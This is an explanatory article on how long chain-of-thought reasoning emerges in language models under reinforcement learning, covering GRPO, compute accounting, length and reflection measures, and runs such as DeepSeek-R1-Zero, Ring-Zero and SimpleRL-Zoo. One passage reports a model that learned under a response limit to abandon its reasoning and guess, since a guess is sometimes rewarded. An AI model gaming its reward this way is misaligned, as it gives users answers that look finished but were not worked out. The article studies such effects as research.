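# How long chain-of-thought reasoning emerges in language models as training compute grows

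## Long reasoning, training compute and how emergence is measured

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text a language model writes before its final answer. In 2024, with OpenAI's o1, developers began to release models whose chains of thought run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and include checks, abandoned approaches and fresh starts. A model can learn to reason this way without written examples to copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero mainly by rewarding correct final answers, the model's responses grew longer and these behaviors became more common over the course of training.

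Similar training has produced different results elsewhere. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied nearly the same recipe to ten models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, checking and backtracking appeared in almost no responses at first and in about half of them after training. Two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had these habits from the start and barely changed, though their accuracy rose. An older 7-billion-parameter Mistral model ended up writing incoherent text in a mixture of languages. It remains unclear why the models responded differently and how much of the difference further training could remove.

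### What counts as a long chain of thought

A plain chain of thought can be very short. Asked how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three, a model might write that two cans hold six balls and that five plus six is eleven. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put worked examples like this into the prompt and found that they helped only models of about 100 billion parameters, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) accordingly treated reasoning as something small models rarely do. That threshold no longer holds. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested a base model of 0.8 billion parameters that solved 44% of 500 competition problems and wrote "wait" about twice per thousand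 tokens.

Long CoT means more than a high token count. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, a preprint of February 2025, gave a definition in two parts. The reasoning must be longer than usual, and it must also show more sophisticated behaviour, such as

- branching and backtracking, where the model explores several paths and returns to an earlier point when one fails;
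- error validation and correction, where the model notices a mistake or inconsistency in its own steps and repairs it.

A three-line solution with a quick check fails the first part of the definition, and a response that repeats one sentence until it reaches the length limit fails the second. The definition sets no minimum number of tokens, so what counts as "longer than usual" depends on the model and the problem.

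Yang, Tong and colleagues (2025) state in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the conference version of the same work, that reasoning abilities tend to emerge as training compute grows, but are not guaranteed to. Long CoT emerges when it appears during training without anyone demonstrating it or rewarding it directly. This excludes long CoT learned by imitating responses that already contain checks, or through length shaping, which makes the reward depend on response length as well as correctness. Emergence can be gradual, with a habit developing over hundreds of updates. If the model already checks its work occasionally before training, and training makes the checks more frequent, the change is better described as amplification. Distinguishing amplification from emergence requires examining the model carefully before training starts.

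### From base model to reinforcement learning

Developers first create a base model by pretraining it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Many end pretraining with a stage called mid-training, which uses a selected mixture of data, often rich in mathematics, code or reasoning traces.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead samples its own responses, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. RL with verifiable rewards scores responses by checking their outcomes, such as by comparing a number with the known solution or running a program against test cases. Zero RL applies this kind of training to a base model without SFT first.

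The check covers only the end of the response. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) points out that several chains of thought may reach a correct answer, and that the check does not identify which steps led to it. It also proves that training with such a check can fail on very simple multi-step problems when the base model is poor.

Many of the experiments use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each response against the others sampled for the same question. If a group has G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

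A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the tokens of the four correct responses more probable and those of the other twelve less so, within a limit on how far one update can move them. Every token in a response carries the same advantage, so a "wait" in a correct solution gets the same kind of push as the line of algebra that settled the matter.

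The size of the push depends on how rare success was:

| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none in the group |

In the first and last rows, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the answers. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scored wrong answers −1 instead of 0. This changes none of the figures in the table, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the spread.

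On hard problems, groups often contain no correct response. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, about 85% of groups of 16 will be all wrong; if it succeeds once in ten, about 19% will be. The same arithmetic applies to pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k sampled responses. If the base model fails a problem at pass@16, GRPO has nothing to reinforce in a group of that size, even if some of the attempts contain good but unfinished reasoning.

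Two further settings can change response length without any new reasoning. The first is the KL penalty, a term in the training objective that discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen earlier copy of itself. DeepSeek's version is zero when the two models give a response the same probability and grows as they diverge. If the trained model makes a response twice as probable as the reference does, the term is about 0.19, which DeepSeek multiplied by 0.001 before subtracting it. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. Yu and colleagues dropped the penalty, arguing that a model learning long CoT has to move far from where it began.

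The response limit is the largest number of tokens a response may have in training. Zeng and colleagues set it at 8,192, and DeepSeek set it at 32,768 and later 65,536. A response that hits the limit before giving an answer usually receives no reward. In the group above, that means an advantage of −0.58, the same as for a wrong answer, even if the reasoning was sound and needed only a few more tokens. Yeo and colleagues describe this as an implicit penalty on length. In their runs, responses lengthened until they reached the limit, and then the share that exceeded it levelled off. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns against treating a truncated answer as a wrong one.

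### Three kinds of training compute

"More compute" can refer to pretraining, SFT or RL, and a result about one may not hold for another. A longer pretraining run changes what the base model can do before SFT or RL. More SFT means more imitation, and more RL means more attempts and more updates based on them.

Training compute is easiest to compare across settings when it is counted in arithmetic operations. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess-playing language models through pretraining, SFT and RL, and gave the usual estimates. Running a model over a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on that token takes about 6. Pretraining or SFT of a model with N parameters on T tokens therefore takes roughly 6NT operations. RL takes about 10N operations per token: 2N to generate it, 2N to run the reference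 model over it for the KL penalty, and 6N for the update. Without a reference model, RL takes about 8N.

Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 billion tokens of long CoT, which takes about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. RL on the same model, with a reference model, would use the same amount of compute for 2.1 billion tokens. Ignoring prompts, that is 4.2 million responses of 500 tokens or 420,000 responses of 5,000 tokens.

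When responses get longer during RL, each step uses more compute, so length and RL compute rise together whatever causes the lengthening. A graph of length against operations therefore cannot show by itself that more compute produced longer responses.

Published compute counts also differ in what they include. *Planner-R1* (2025) counts only the updates, leaving out generation and the reference model. By Shen and colleagues' estimates, this would omit about 40% of operations. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), generation took 89% of the total. That study trained agents, counted every token they read or wrote, and dropped groups with equal rewards before the update.

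Steps are easier to report but harder to compare, because the amount of sampling per step varies. One of DeepSeek's steps covers 32 questions with 16 responses each, or 512 responses in all. Zeng and colleagues used batches 16 times as large, with 8 responses to each of 1,024 questions. Yu and colleagues kept sampling until every group in a batch held both right and wrong answers. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that "steps" in such work normally means updates, and that there may be several times as many rounds of sampling (it gives five times as an example). If a model solves a problem one time in ten, it takes about ten responses on average to get both a right and a wrong answer.

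The unit used to measure training can change which method looks better. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared training with 64 responses per problem to training with 5, on grade-school mathematics. Using 64 responses gave much faster progress per training example, but using 5 was ahead early on when progress was measured per operation, and 64 caught up only later.

GPU-hours, the time graphics processors spend on a job, also depend on how efficiently the hardware is used. The research group Epoch AI assumes that pretraining and SFT use 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL only 5 to 20%, because generating text uses the hardware less fully. 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations would take about 190 GPU-hours of SFT or about 380 of RL at the midpoints of those ranges, on the chip Epoch AI uses as its standard.

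### Measuring emergence

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a given model acquired long CoT in training. Yu and colleagues report that their model, trained from Qwen2.5-32B, showed virtually no checking or reflection early in RL and clear reflection later, which they illustrate with sample responses. Zeng and colleagues trained the same base model and found strong reasoning behavior from the start that changed little. The two groups used different training problems and, more importantly, different ways of detecting the behavior.

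Mean response length is the easiest measure to compute, but a few very long responses can dominate it. If 90 of 100 responses stop at 800 tokens and the other 10 run to a limit of 8,192, the mean is about 1,540. If further training eliminates the very long responses and every response now ends at 900 tokens, the mean falls by about two fifths even though the typical solution has become longer. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and mistake repetition for longer reasoning.

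A rise in response length during training may also be a return towards the longer responses of the base model. Yeo and colleagues ran zero RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and saw length drop, then climb, without ever exceeding the base model's starting point. The model's divergence from its base shrank during the climb, and they suspected that the KL penalty was pulling it back towards its earlier, longer responses. They did not test this by training without the penalty. Even so, the pattern makes a rising curve poor evidence that long reasoning has emerged when the graph omits the base model's length.

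Zeng and colleagues therefore also tracked the average length of responses that stop normally and the share of responses that the limit cuts off. Together, these measurements showed that the older Mistral model's rising mean length was not a sign of progress. In most of their other models, the share cut off stayed below 5% while the normal stopping length rose, which is much better evidence that the reasoning itself had lengthened.

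The average length of responses that stop normally and the share cut off at the token limit can each mislead on their own. The average leaves out the longest attempts, some of which may be sound reasoning cut off by the limit, and it can rise because a higher limit lets those attempts finish. It may also include responses that stop normally but are padded. The share cut off depends on where the researchers set the limit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can handle only about 4,000 tokens, and Zeng and colleagues found that the swings in its mean response length came largely from changes in how many responses exceeded the limit.

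No measure of length captures the second half of the definition, so researchers also count reflection markers, words such as "wait" or "alternatively" that often introduce a check or a change of approach. Yeo and colleagues counted five: "wait", "recheck", "alternatively", "retry" and "however". The unit matters here too, because if a model writes "wait" at a constant rate per thousand tokens and its responses double in length, the count per response doubles with no change in style. The markers also don't reliably indicate reflection, since a model can recompute a result without announcing it, or write "wait" and check nothing. Kou and colleagues examined 18 zero-RL runs that started from base models that lacked the word "wait". In 17 of them, the word stayed nearly absent while accuracy rose.

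The alternative is to have a second language model read the responses. Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label backtracking, verification, subgoal setting (splitting a problem into smaller ones) and enumeration (working through all the cases), and reported the share of responses with each. This catches checks that no marker introduces. But the share can rise just because responses get longer, since a longer response has more places where a label might apply. They also instructed GPT-4o to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors", which may have inflated the share. Kou and colleagues found that judge models' labels can even show the opposite trend to the one human readers see in the same responses.

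## Large training runs reported by their developers

The best-known case of long chain-of-thought reasoning emerging in training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Nature* published a revised paper on it later that year, with a supplement covering costs, word counts and failed attempts. Other developers have since described their own runs, including one on a trillion-parameter model.

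### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts base model with 671 billion parameters, in which each token passes through only 37 billion. It used no supervised fine-tuning. It prompted the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, without mentioning checking, backtracking or length. It gave one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for keeping to the format.

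Training ran for 10,400 steps, during which the model generated about 5.3 million responses. *DeepSeek-R1* reports the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a set of 30 competition problems for strong high-school students. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer among several samples. The average length of responses to the training problems also rose steadily.

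At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the response limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. Length rose partly because responses that the old limit would have cut off could now continue. The jump in accuracy is harder to explain. The model may have begun to learn from solutions it previously could not finish, since a correct solution of 40,000 tokens could now earn a reward. Test responses may also have had more room. However, DeepSeek capped responses at 32,768 tokens for its final benchmark scores, and if it used the same cap for tests during training, extra room in the test cannot explain the jump in accuracy.

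The late gains came mostly from hard problems. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5, accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90 to 95% and stayed there. Accuracy on level 5 rose from about 55% to 90%.

The RL run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours. DeepSeek reports a total of 101,000 GPU-hours, which it says cost $202,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek had pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual estimate takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Assuming the RL responses averaged 10,000 tokens, RL took about 2 × 10²² operations, less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining.

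### The "aha moment" and the word "wait"

An intermediate version of the model produced the paper's most quoted passage while trying to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squared both sides twice and reached x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Some lines later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. DeepSeek presents this as an "aha moment" for both the model and the researchers.

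The algebra printed before the interruption is correct. The equation factors into (x² − x − a)(x² + x + 1 − a) = 0, and the second factor gives the only real solution, x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. So the excerpt shows the model going back over its work, but not finding or repairing a mistake. Because it is a single passage that DeepSeek selected, it cannot show how common such behavior was.

The supplement has better evidence on that point. DeepSeek asked three experts for words that suggest reflection and merged their lists into a set of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over training. However, the responses also got longer, which raises the count by itself.

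The curve for "wait" alone is more informative, because growing response length can't easily explain how sharply the word's use rose. It was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages. However, the spikes began at about the time DeepSeek doubled the response limit, so they could reflect either that change or a new stage of learning.

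The word "wait" can also come from earlier training. In OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models, Kou and colleagues found that the word became common during mid-training, before any RL. DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model's pretraining data also included a good deal of reasoning text.

### Smaller base models

DeepSeek first tried this kind of training on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, even though their responses got longer, and the longer responses tended to be repetitive. DeepSeek then moved to models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters and saw substantial gains. It concluded that the success of RL from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity, and recommended that other researchers use large models.

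Another experiment in the same paper complicates this advice. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialized in mathematics, with about 10,000 RL updates. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose this base model because Alibaba had released it in August 2024, a month before o1, so its training data could not include the output of such reasoning models. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore gain a lot from zero RL. The two models that failed may have been too small or lacked suitable pretraining, but it is hard to tell because DeepSeek doesn't name them or give their settings.

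Later small models have also produced much longer responses. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) includes a zero-RL run on Qwen3-4B, a newer Alibaba model, with 8 GPUs and a single set of mathematics problems. By step 460, the median response had grown from 521 to 3,917 tokens. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 7% to about 50%, mostly in the first 50 steps. Some of that gain came from the model learning to finish its answers, since the share of responses without a valid final answer fell from 41% to 3%.

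This run used about 470,000 responses, less than a tenth of DeepSeek's total, and its model was smaller than either of the early DeepSeek models that had failed. By 2026, 4 billion parameters were enough for useful growth in response length. The reason may well be that the newer base model had learned more before RL, but this run alone can't confirm it.

### A trillion-parameter run

In July 2026 researchers at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, and several universities reported zero RL on a much larger scale. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained Ring-2.5-1T-Zero from a base model with a trillion parameters, of which 63 billion are active for each token. They put a second model, with 104 billion parameters and 7.4 billion active, through the first stage for comparison. The full procedure has four stages:

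1. RL from the base model, with a response limit that rises from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.
2. Self-distillation, in which the researchers sample several responses to each problem from the trained model and keep the shortest correct one. The model removes whatever it judges redundant, and the researchers fine-tune the original base model on the result.
3. More RL, with a loss that no longer favors long responses.
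4. A last round of RL that teaches the model to work within a low, medium or high token budget.

Only the first stage is zero RL in the strict sense, and the developers designed it to produce longer responses. They note that base models tend to answer briefly, and say they chose a token-level loss to "explicitly encourage longer generation". This loss adds up every token's contribution without dividing by response length, so a correct response of 8,000 tokens contributes eight times as many terms to the update as a correct response of 1,000 tokens with the same advantage. Dividing each sum by the length of its response gives both the same total weight. When Tang and colleagues tried this division on the smaller model, response length stayed flat.

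Some of the growth in Ring's responses was therefore built into the training. The reward did not depend on length, so this was not length shaping in the usual sense, but the effect was similar. DeepSeek's choice of algorithm, GRPO, was not entirely neutral with respect to length either. *DeepSeek-R1* observes that PPO, an older RL algorithm, usually applies the KL penalty at each token, and that the accumulated penalty may stop responses from growing. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss instead.

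The second stage suggests that some of the length of Ring's solutions was unnecessary. The model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 after the first stage, while the base model fine-tuned on the shortened solutions scored 92.3%. Selecting correct solutions probably helped too, but the cuts clearly did not remove anything the model needed. The third stage raised the score to 93.5%.

The comparison between the two sizes covers the first stage only:

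| | 1-trillion-parameter model | 104-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters per token | 63 billion | 7.4 billion |
| RL steps | 3,600 | 5,200 |
| AIME 2024 | 89.1% | 71.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 63.5% |

The larger model learned more from fewer steps, which Tang and colleagues describe as better sample efficiency, but it did not use less compute. Each token takes about 8.5 times as much compute in the larger model, so if batches and response lengths were similar, its 3,600 steps took roughly six times as many operations as the smaller model's 5,200. It also had the benefit of pretraining that used more compute. The smaller model might have caught up if given six times the RL compute, although the paper's curves give little reason to expect it.

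Tang and colleagues also report that the 104-billion-parameter model needed a hand-designed reward to produce structured formatting and self-verification, while the trillion-parameter model developed both without one. They present this as a case of the "bitter lesson", the idea that general methods with more computation eventually outperform methods built on human insight.

This would be important evidence that scale can replace deliberate shaping, but the report supports it mainly with selected examples. In one, the model finds the volume of liquid in a horizontal cylindrical tank, then checks the result against a standard formula and an integral. The check is genuine and the answer is right, but the report does not count how often either model made such checks before or after training. It also describes the two runs as having identical configurations, which is hard to reconcile with an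 extra reward in one of them, unless that reward belonged to a separate experiment.

In another example, the model is asked to count the triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal drawn. It works for a while, mentions the time it has spent, and guesses 20. The correct number is 110, because any horizontal line and any vertical line form a triangle with the diagonal unless all three meet at a point. Tang and colleagues call this behavior "context anxiety". They attribute it to the response limit, since a response without a final answer gets no reward, while a guess is sometimes right. Training with a limit can therefore teach a model to abandon its reasoning as well as to extend it.

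Both developers found that their smaller models did better when trained to imitate a larger model than when trained with zero RL. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with RL for more than 10,000 steps and reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model reached 72.6% after SFT on responses curated with the help of DeepSeek-R1, the company's full reasoning model. For the 104-billion-parameter Ring model, the corresponding figures were 71.2% and 86.2%. The smaller models could evidently produce long reasoning of this quality once they had examples of it, but they had not learned to do so from their own RL runs, at least not in the number of steps they were given.

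### Longer answers to problems already solved

Tang and colleagues found that responses kept growing even on questions the model already answered perfectly at the first attempt, which suggests that learning to solve harder problems was not the only cause. They call this continued growth "length inertia" and attribute it to the token-level loss.

Their average length for questions a model answers perfectly could rise even if no single answer got longer, because harder questions join that group as the model improves, and harder questions need longer solutions. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) avoids this problem by listing the questions a model finds easy at one checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) and testing the other checkpoints on the same list. Whichever checkpoint supplied the list, responses continued to lengthen while accuracy stayed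 about level, so at least in that run, some of the extra length did not improve accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1 uses more tokens on harder problems. On competition problems from 2024, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for the simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest, and it answers "1 + 1 = ?" in under 100. But its brevity on very easy questions is at least partly imitation, because DeepSeek-R1, unlike DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went through SFT, and DeepSeek deliberately included short answers to simple sums in the SFT data. Even so, *DeepSeek-R1* lists overthinking on simple questions among the model's remaining faults.

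### Accuracy curves and a penalty on thinking time

Companies publish curves of accuracy more often than curves of reasoning length. The first well-known accuracy curve appeared in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It plots o1's accuracy on AIME against RL compute on a logarithmic scale, and the points rise fairly smoothly. A straight line on this scale would mean that each doubling of compute adds about the same number of percentage points. A second plot shows a similar rise as the model uses more compute to answer. The finished model averaged 74% on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem.

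OpenAI did not publish a curve of response length against RL compute, so the two plots do not establish that more RL made o1 more accurate by making it think longer. OpenAI says that o1 learned through RL to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when one fails, but it gives no figures for how these behaviors developed and keeps the raw chains of thought hidden. The compute axis also has no numbers.

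Microsoft AI (2026) reported in June that MAI-Thinking-1, a trillion-parameter model trained without distilling other companies' models, improved log-linearly over a long period of RL. This is further evidence that accuracy keeps rising with RL compute over long runs, but it does not establish that reasoning must keep getting longer for accuracy to rise.

Meta reports in *Introducing Muse Spark* (8 April 2026) that it rewarded correct answers and penalized thinking time. On some evaluations, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer. Its reasoning then became much shorter while it continued to solve the problems, then lengthened again as performance rose further. Meta calls this a phase transition.

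Meta has not published the formula for its penalty, but a simple one shows how the first two phases could arise. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and every thousand tokens reduces the reward by 0.01. Five thousand extra tokens then increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. Early in training, they may do so on many problems. Once the model solves most of those problems, extra tokens add little accuracy, and shortening responses becomes the easier way to increase the reward. The second lengthening could follow if the model has learned to use its tokens better, so that longer attempts at the remaining problems again improve accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty.

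The last part of this explanation is a guess, since Meta's post gives no token counts and no comparison with a run that lacked the penalty. In Ring's first stage the loss favored long responses, so longer responses were expected. But Muse Spark's responses grew longer in two separate phases even though the reward penalized length, which suggests that the longer reasoning produced enough additional correct answers to outweigh the penalty. A researcher who stopped in the middle phase, when responses got shorter, would have concluded that more RL makes reasoning shorter.

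### Length in models that use tools

By late 2026 many developers were training models to work as agents, which call tools and read the results over many turns. An agent's trajectory (the full record of a task) includes a lot of text that the model did not write. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open-source models, gives both the total length and the length of the model's own text for a model trained to search. During RL its average trajectory grew from 53,700 to 62,000 tokens, but the part the model wrote grew only from 9,100 to 10,100. About seven eighths of the increase was retrieved text.

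A second model in the same family, trained for general tool use, changed more. Over 100 steps, its trajectories grew from 10,700 to 18,300 tokens and its score rose from 47.3% to 53.0%. The number of turns rose from 13.4 to 19.3 and each turn became only about a fifth longer, so most of the added length came from extra turns. Taking more turns may be a form of persistence or checking, but it is different from writing a longer chain of thought before a single answer.

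*K2-Horizon* also mentions that long trajectories take longer to finish, so they tend to be counted at a later step than short ones that started at the same time. This delay can account for part of an apparent rise in average length during training.

### Settings that change together

A single run is enough to prove that something can happen. DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that a model can acquire long and useful reasoning through RL on final answers, with no SFT examples to imitate. Explaining why it happened is much harder, because developers of large runs adjust several settings as they go. The first stage of Ring's training followed this schedule:

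| Step | Change |
|---|---|
| 800 | Response limit doubles to about 8,000 tokens |
| 1,600 | Limit doubles to 16,000 |
| 2,400 | Limit doubles to 32,000 |
| 2,800 | Harder training problems replace the initial set |
| 3,200 | Limit doubles to 64,000 |

The 89.1% score comes from step 3,600, 400 steps after the last change. At some point the researchers also switched from checking answers with rules to checking them with a language model, because simple matching cannot judge the answers to harder problems. Responses grew longer throughout. The higher limits, harder problems, token-level loss and additional updates could each have contributed, but the curves do not show how much each did.

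DeepSeek changed less during its run, so raising the length limit at step 8,200 comes closer to an experiment. To measure the effect of the higher limit, the company would have had to continue training two copies of the model from that step, one with each limit. The remaining 2,200 steps were about a fifth of the run. At the run's average GPU-hours per step, the second copy would have taken another 21,000 GPU-hours, and probably somewhat more because responses are longer late in training. Two copies would still not show how much the result varies by chance between runs.

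Few developers pay to repeat a full-scale training run with only the base model, loss or response limit changed. Researchers can afford to do this at the size of the Qwen3-4B run, which needed only 8 GPUs.

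## The same training applied to different base models and tasks

*SimpleRL-Zoo* is the broadest comparison of different base models given the same training. Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models from four developers with GRPO, on about 8,000 mathematics problems each, and rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy rose in all ten models, and average response length rose in nine. One of those nine, the older Mistral model, ended up writing incoherent text, so the growth could reflect longer reasoning in only eight.

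### Ten base models, nearly one recipe

The accuracy figures below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. The easy problems are grade-school questions and level 1 MATH problems, the medium ones come from MATH levels 1 to 4, and the hard ones come from MATH levels 3 to 5.

| Base model | Training problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | easy | 5.3% | 18.6% |
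| Llama-3.1-8B | easy | 10.6% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | easy | 11.3% | 29.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | hard | 27.6% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | medium | 12.1% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | hard | 18.5% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | hard | 40.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | hard | 37.2% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | hard | 43.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | hard | 45.9% | 61.9% |

The models differed much more in how their reasoning changed. According to GPT-4o's labels on a set of olympiad problems, verification and backtracking rose from almost none of Mistral-Small-24B's responses to about half. In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, verification and enumeration became three to four times as common. The two smallest Qwen models mainly learned to split problems into subgoals, which they did four to five times as often after training. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B checked their work from the start and their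 reasoning hardly changed, yet each gained about 15 points of accuracy.

In one of the printed examples from Mistral-Small-24B, the trained model catches its own mistake. It substitutes its first solution back into the original expression, finds that the solution fails a condition, writes "let's try another possibility" and reaches the right answer. In DeepSeek's "aha moment", by contrast, the algebra before the interruption was already correct.

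DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200 in 80 iterations. The run used about 655,000 sampled responses, an eighth of the number DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated. Zeng and colleagues counted how often seven reflection markers, including "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively", appeared in this run. The markers stayed rare, while the behaviors that GPT-4o labeled became much more common. When the researchers read the responses, they found checks that no marker introduced, which a study relying on markers would have missed. In one, the model recalculates a dot product and two magnitudes before working out the cosine of an angle.

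Mistral-7B's accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 21% to 75%, which would be impossible if it wrote only gibberish, so the incoherent text must have been limited to some of the responses or some of the checkpoints. Stronger models can also start writing much longer responses without a matching gain in accuracy. This happened with Mistral-Small-24B when Zeng and colleagues sampled 4 responses per question instead of 8, and training became unstable.

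*SimpleRL-Zoo* describes its settings as the same for every model, but its appendix lists several differences. The choice of problems varied between models, and Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen models got a simpler prompt because the standard one made weak models produce irrelevant text. The KL penalty weight was 0.001 for the two models above 14 billion parameters and 0.0001 for the rest. These were sensible ways to get each model to train at all, but they mean that a difference between, say, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B could come from the problems or the prompt.

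Some of the contrasts hold despite this objection. Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen2.5-32B were trained with the same problems, prompt and penalty, so none of these can explain why Mistral began checking its work during RL while Qwen already did so beforehand. All ten models were also trained with a token-level loss similar to the one Ring's developers chose to encourage length. This loss may have lengthened responses in all ten models, but it cannot explain the differences between them.

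### The null result on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the one model whose responses did not lengthen, had already puzzled Yeo and colleagues. They trained it with PPO on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, following an earlier recipe from Zeng's group. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 77.4% on 500 MATH problems and from 13.3% to 23.3% on AIME 2024, but the rates of the reflection markers barely changed. The base model already wrote "recheck" occasionally, and RL did not make it more frequent.

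Since markers missed the checks that DeepSeek-Math-7B learned, flat marker rates alone would be weak evidence. But response length does not depend on word choice, and it did not grow past the base model's either. Zeng and colleagues also found that the average length of responses that stopped normally hardly changed when they trained the model with PPO and with GRPO. A model that had learned to try several approaches would almost certainly have needed more tokens.

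Response length dropped at first, then rose late in the run. The model's divergence from its base fell during that rise, so Yeo and colleagues suspected that the KL penalty was pulling it back towards the base model's longer responses. If they are right, the responses were unlikely ever to become longer than the base model's.

Yeo and colleagues also found that the mixture of code and prose does not explain the curve. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves some problems in prose and others by writing a Python program and making up its output, since nothing runs the code. Zeng's group had suggested that responses initially got shorter because the model switched from long programs to short prose. But the prose responses were longer than the code ones, both kinds got shorter, and code later became more common again.

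The inference about the penalty is plausible but indirect. A smaller divergence means that the model as a whole moved closer to its base. It does not show that response length moved back too, or that the penalty caused the change. Accuracy kept improving, so the model did not return to its base in every respect. The base model's average length is also an uncertain point of comparison, because base models often keep generating text after giving the answer, and some of these responses may have done so.

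Yeo and colleagues suggest two reasons why long CoT did not appear:

- With 7 billion parameters, the model may be too small to develop such complex behavior quickly. They consider this the main factor.
- In the later stages of pretraining, the model may have seen so many short solutions to MATH-like problems that it could no longer easily learn to write long ones.

Model size cannot be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-Math-7B has as many parameters as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and also specializes in mathematics, yet its responses became four times as long. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B produced longer responses after training. When Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long CoT from a larger model, its average over four benchmarks reached 47.3%, compared with 41.0% after RL alone, so a model of this size can evidently use long reasoning even if it did not develop it through RL.

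Overexposure to short solutions fits the facts better, but neither group varied the pretraining data to test it. Zeng and colleagues offer two other reasons. The model's context of about 4,000 tokens cuts off long attempts, and the model already solved so many of the training problems that it had little to gain from thinking longer. Any or all of these factors could have contributed.

### One base model, several length curves

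The same base model can produce different length curves in different training runs. Zeng and colleagues saw response length grow only slowly in Qwen2.5-32B. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with PPO and no KL penalty in their open project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, and reported that response length and benchmark scores increased together. The DAPO run also started from this model and omitted the penalty. Its responses became much longer, though their length stalled or fell for parts of the run.

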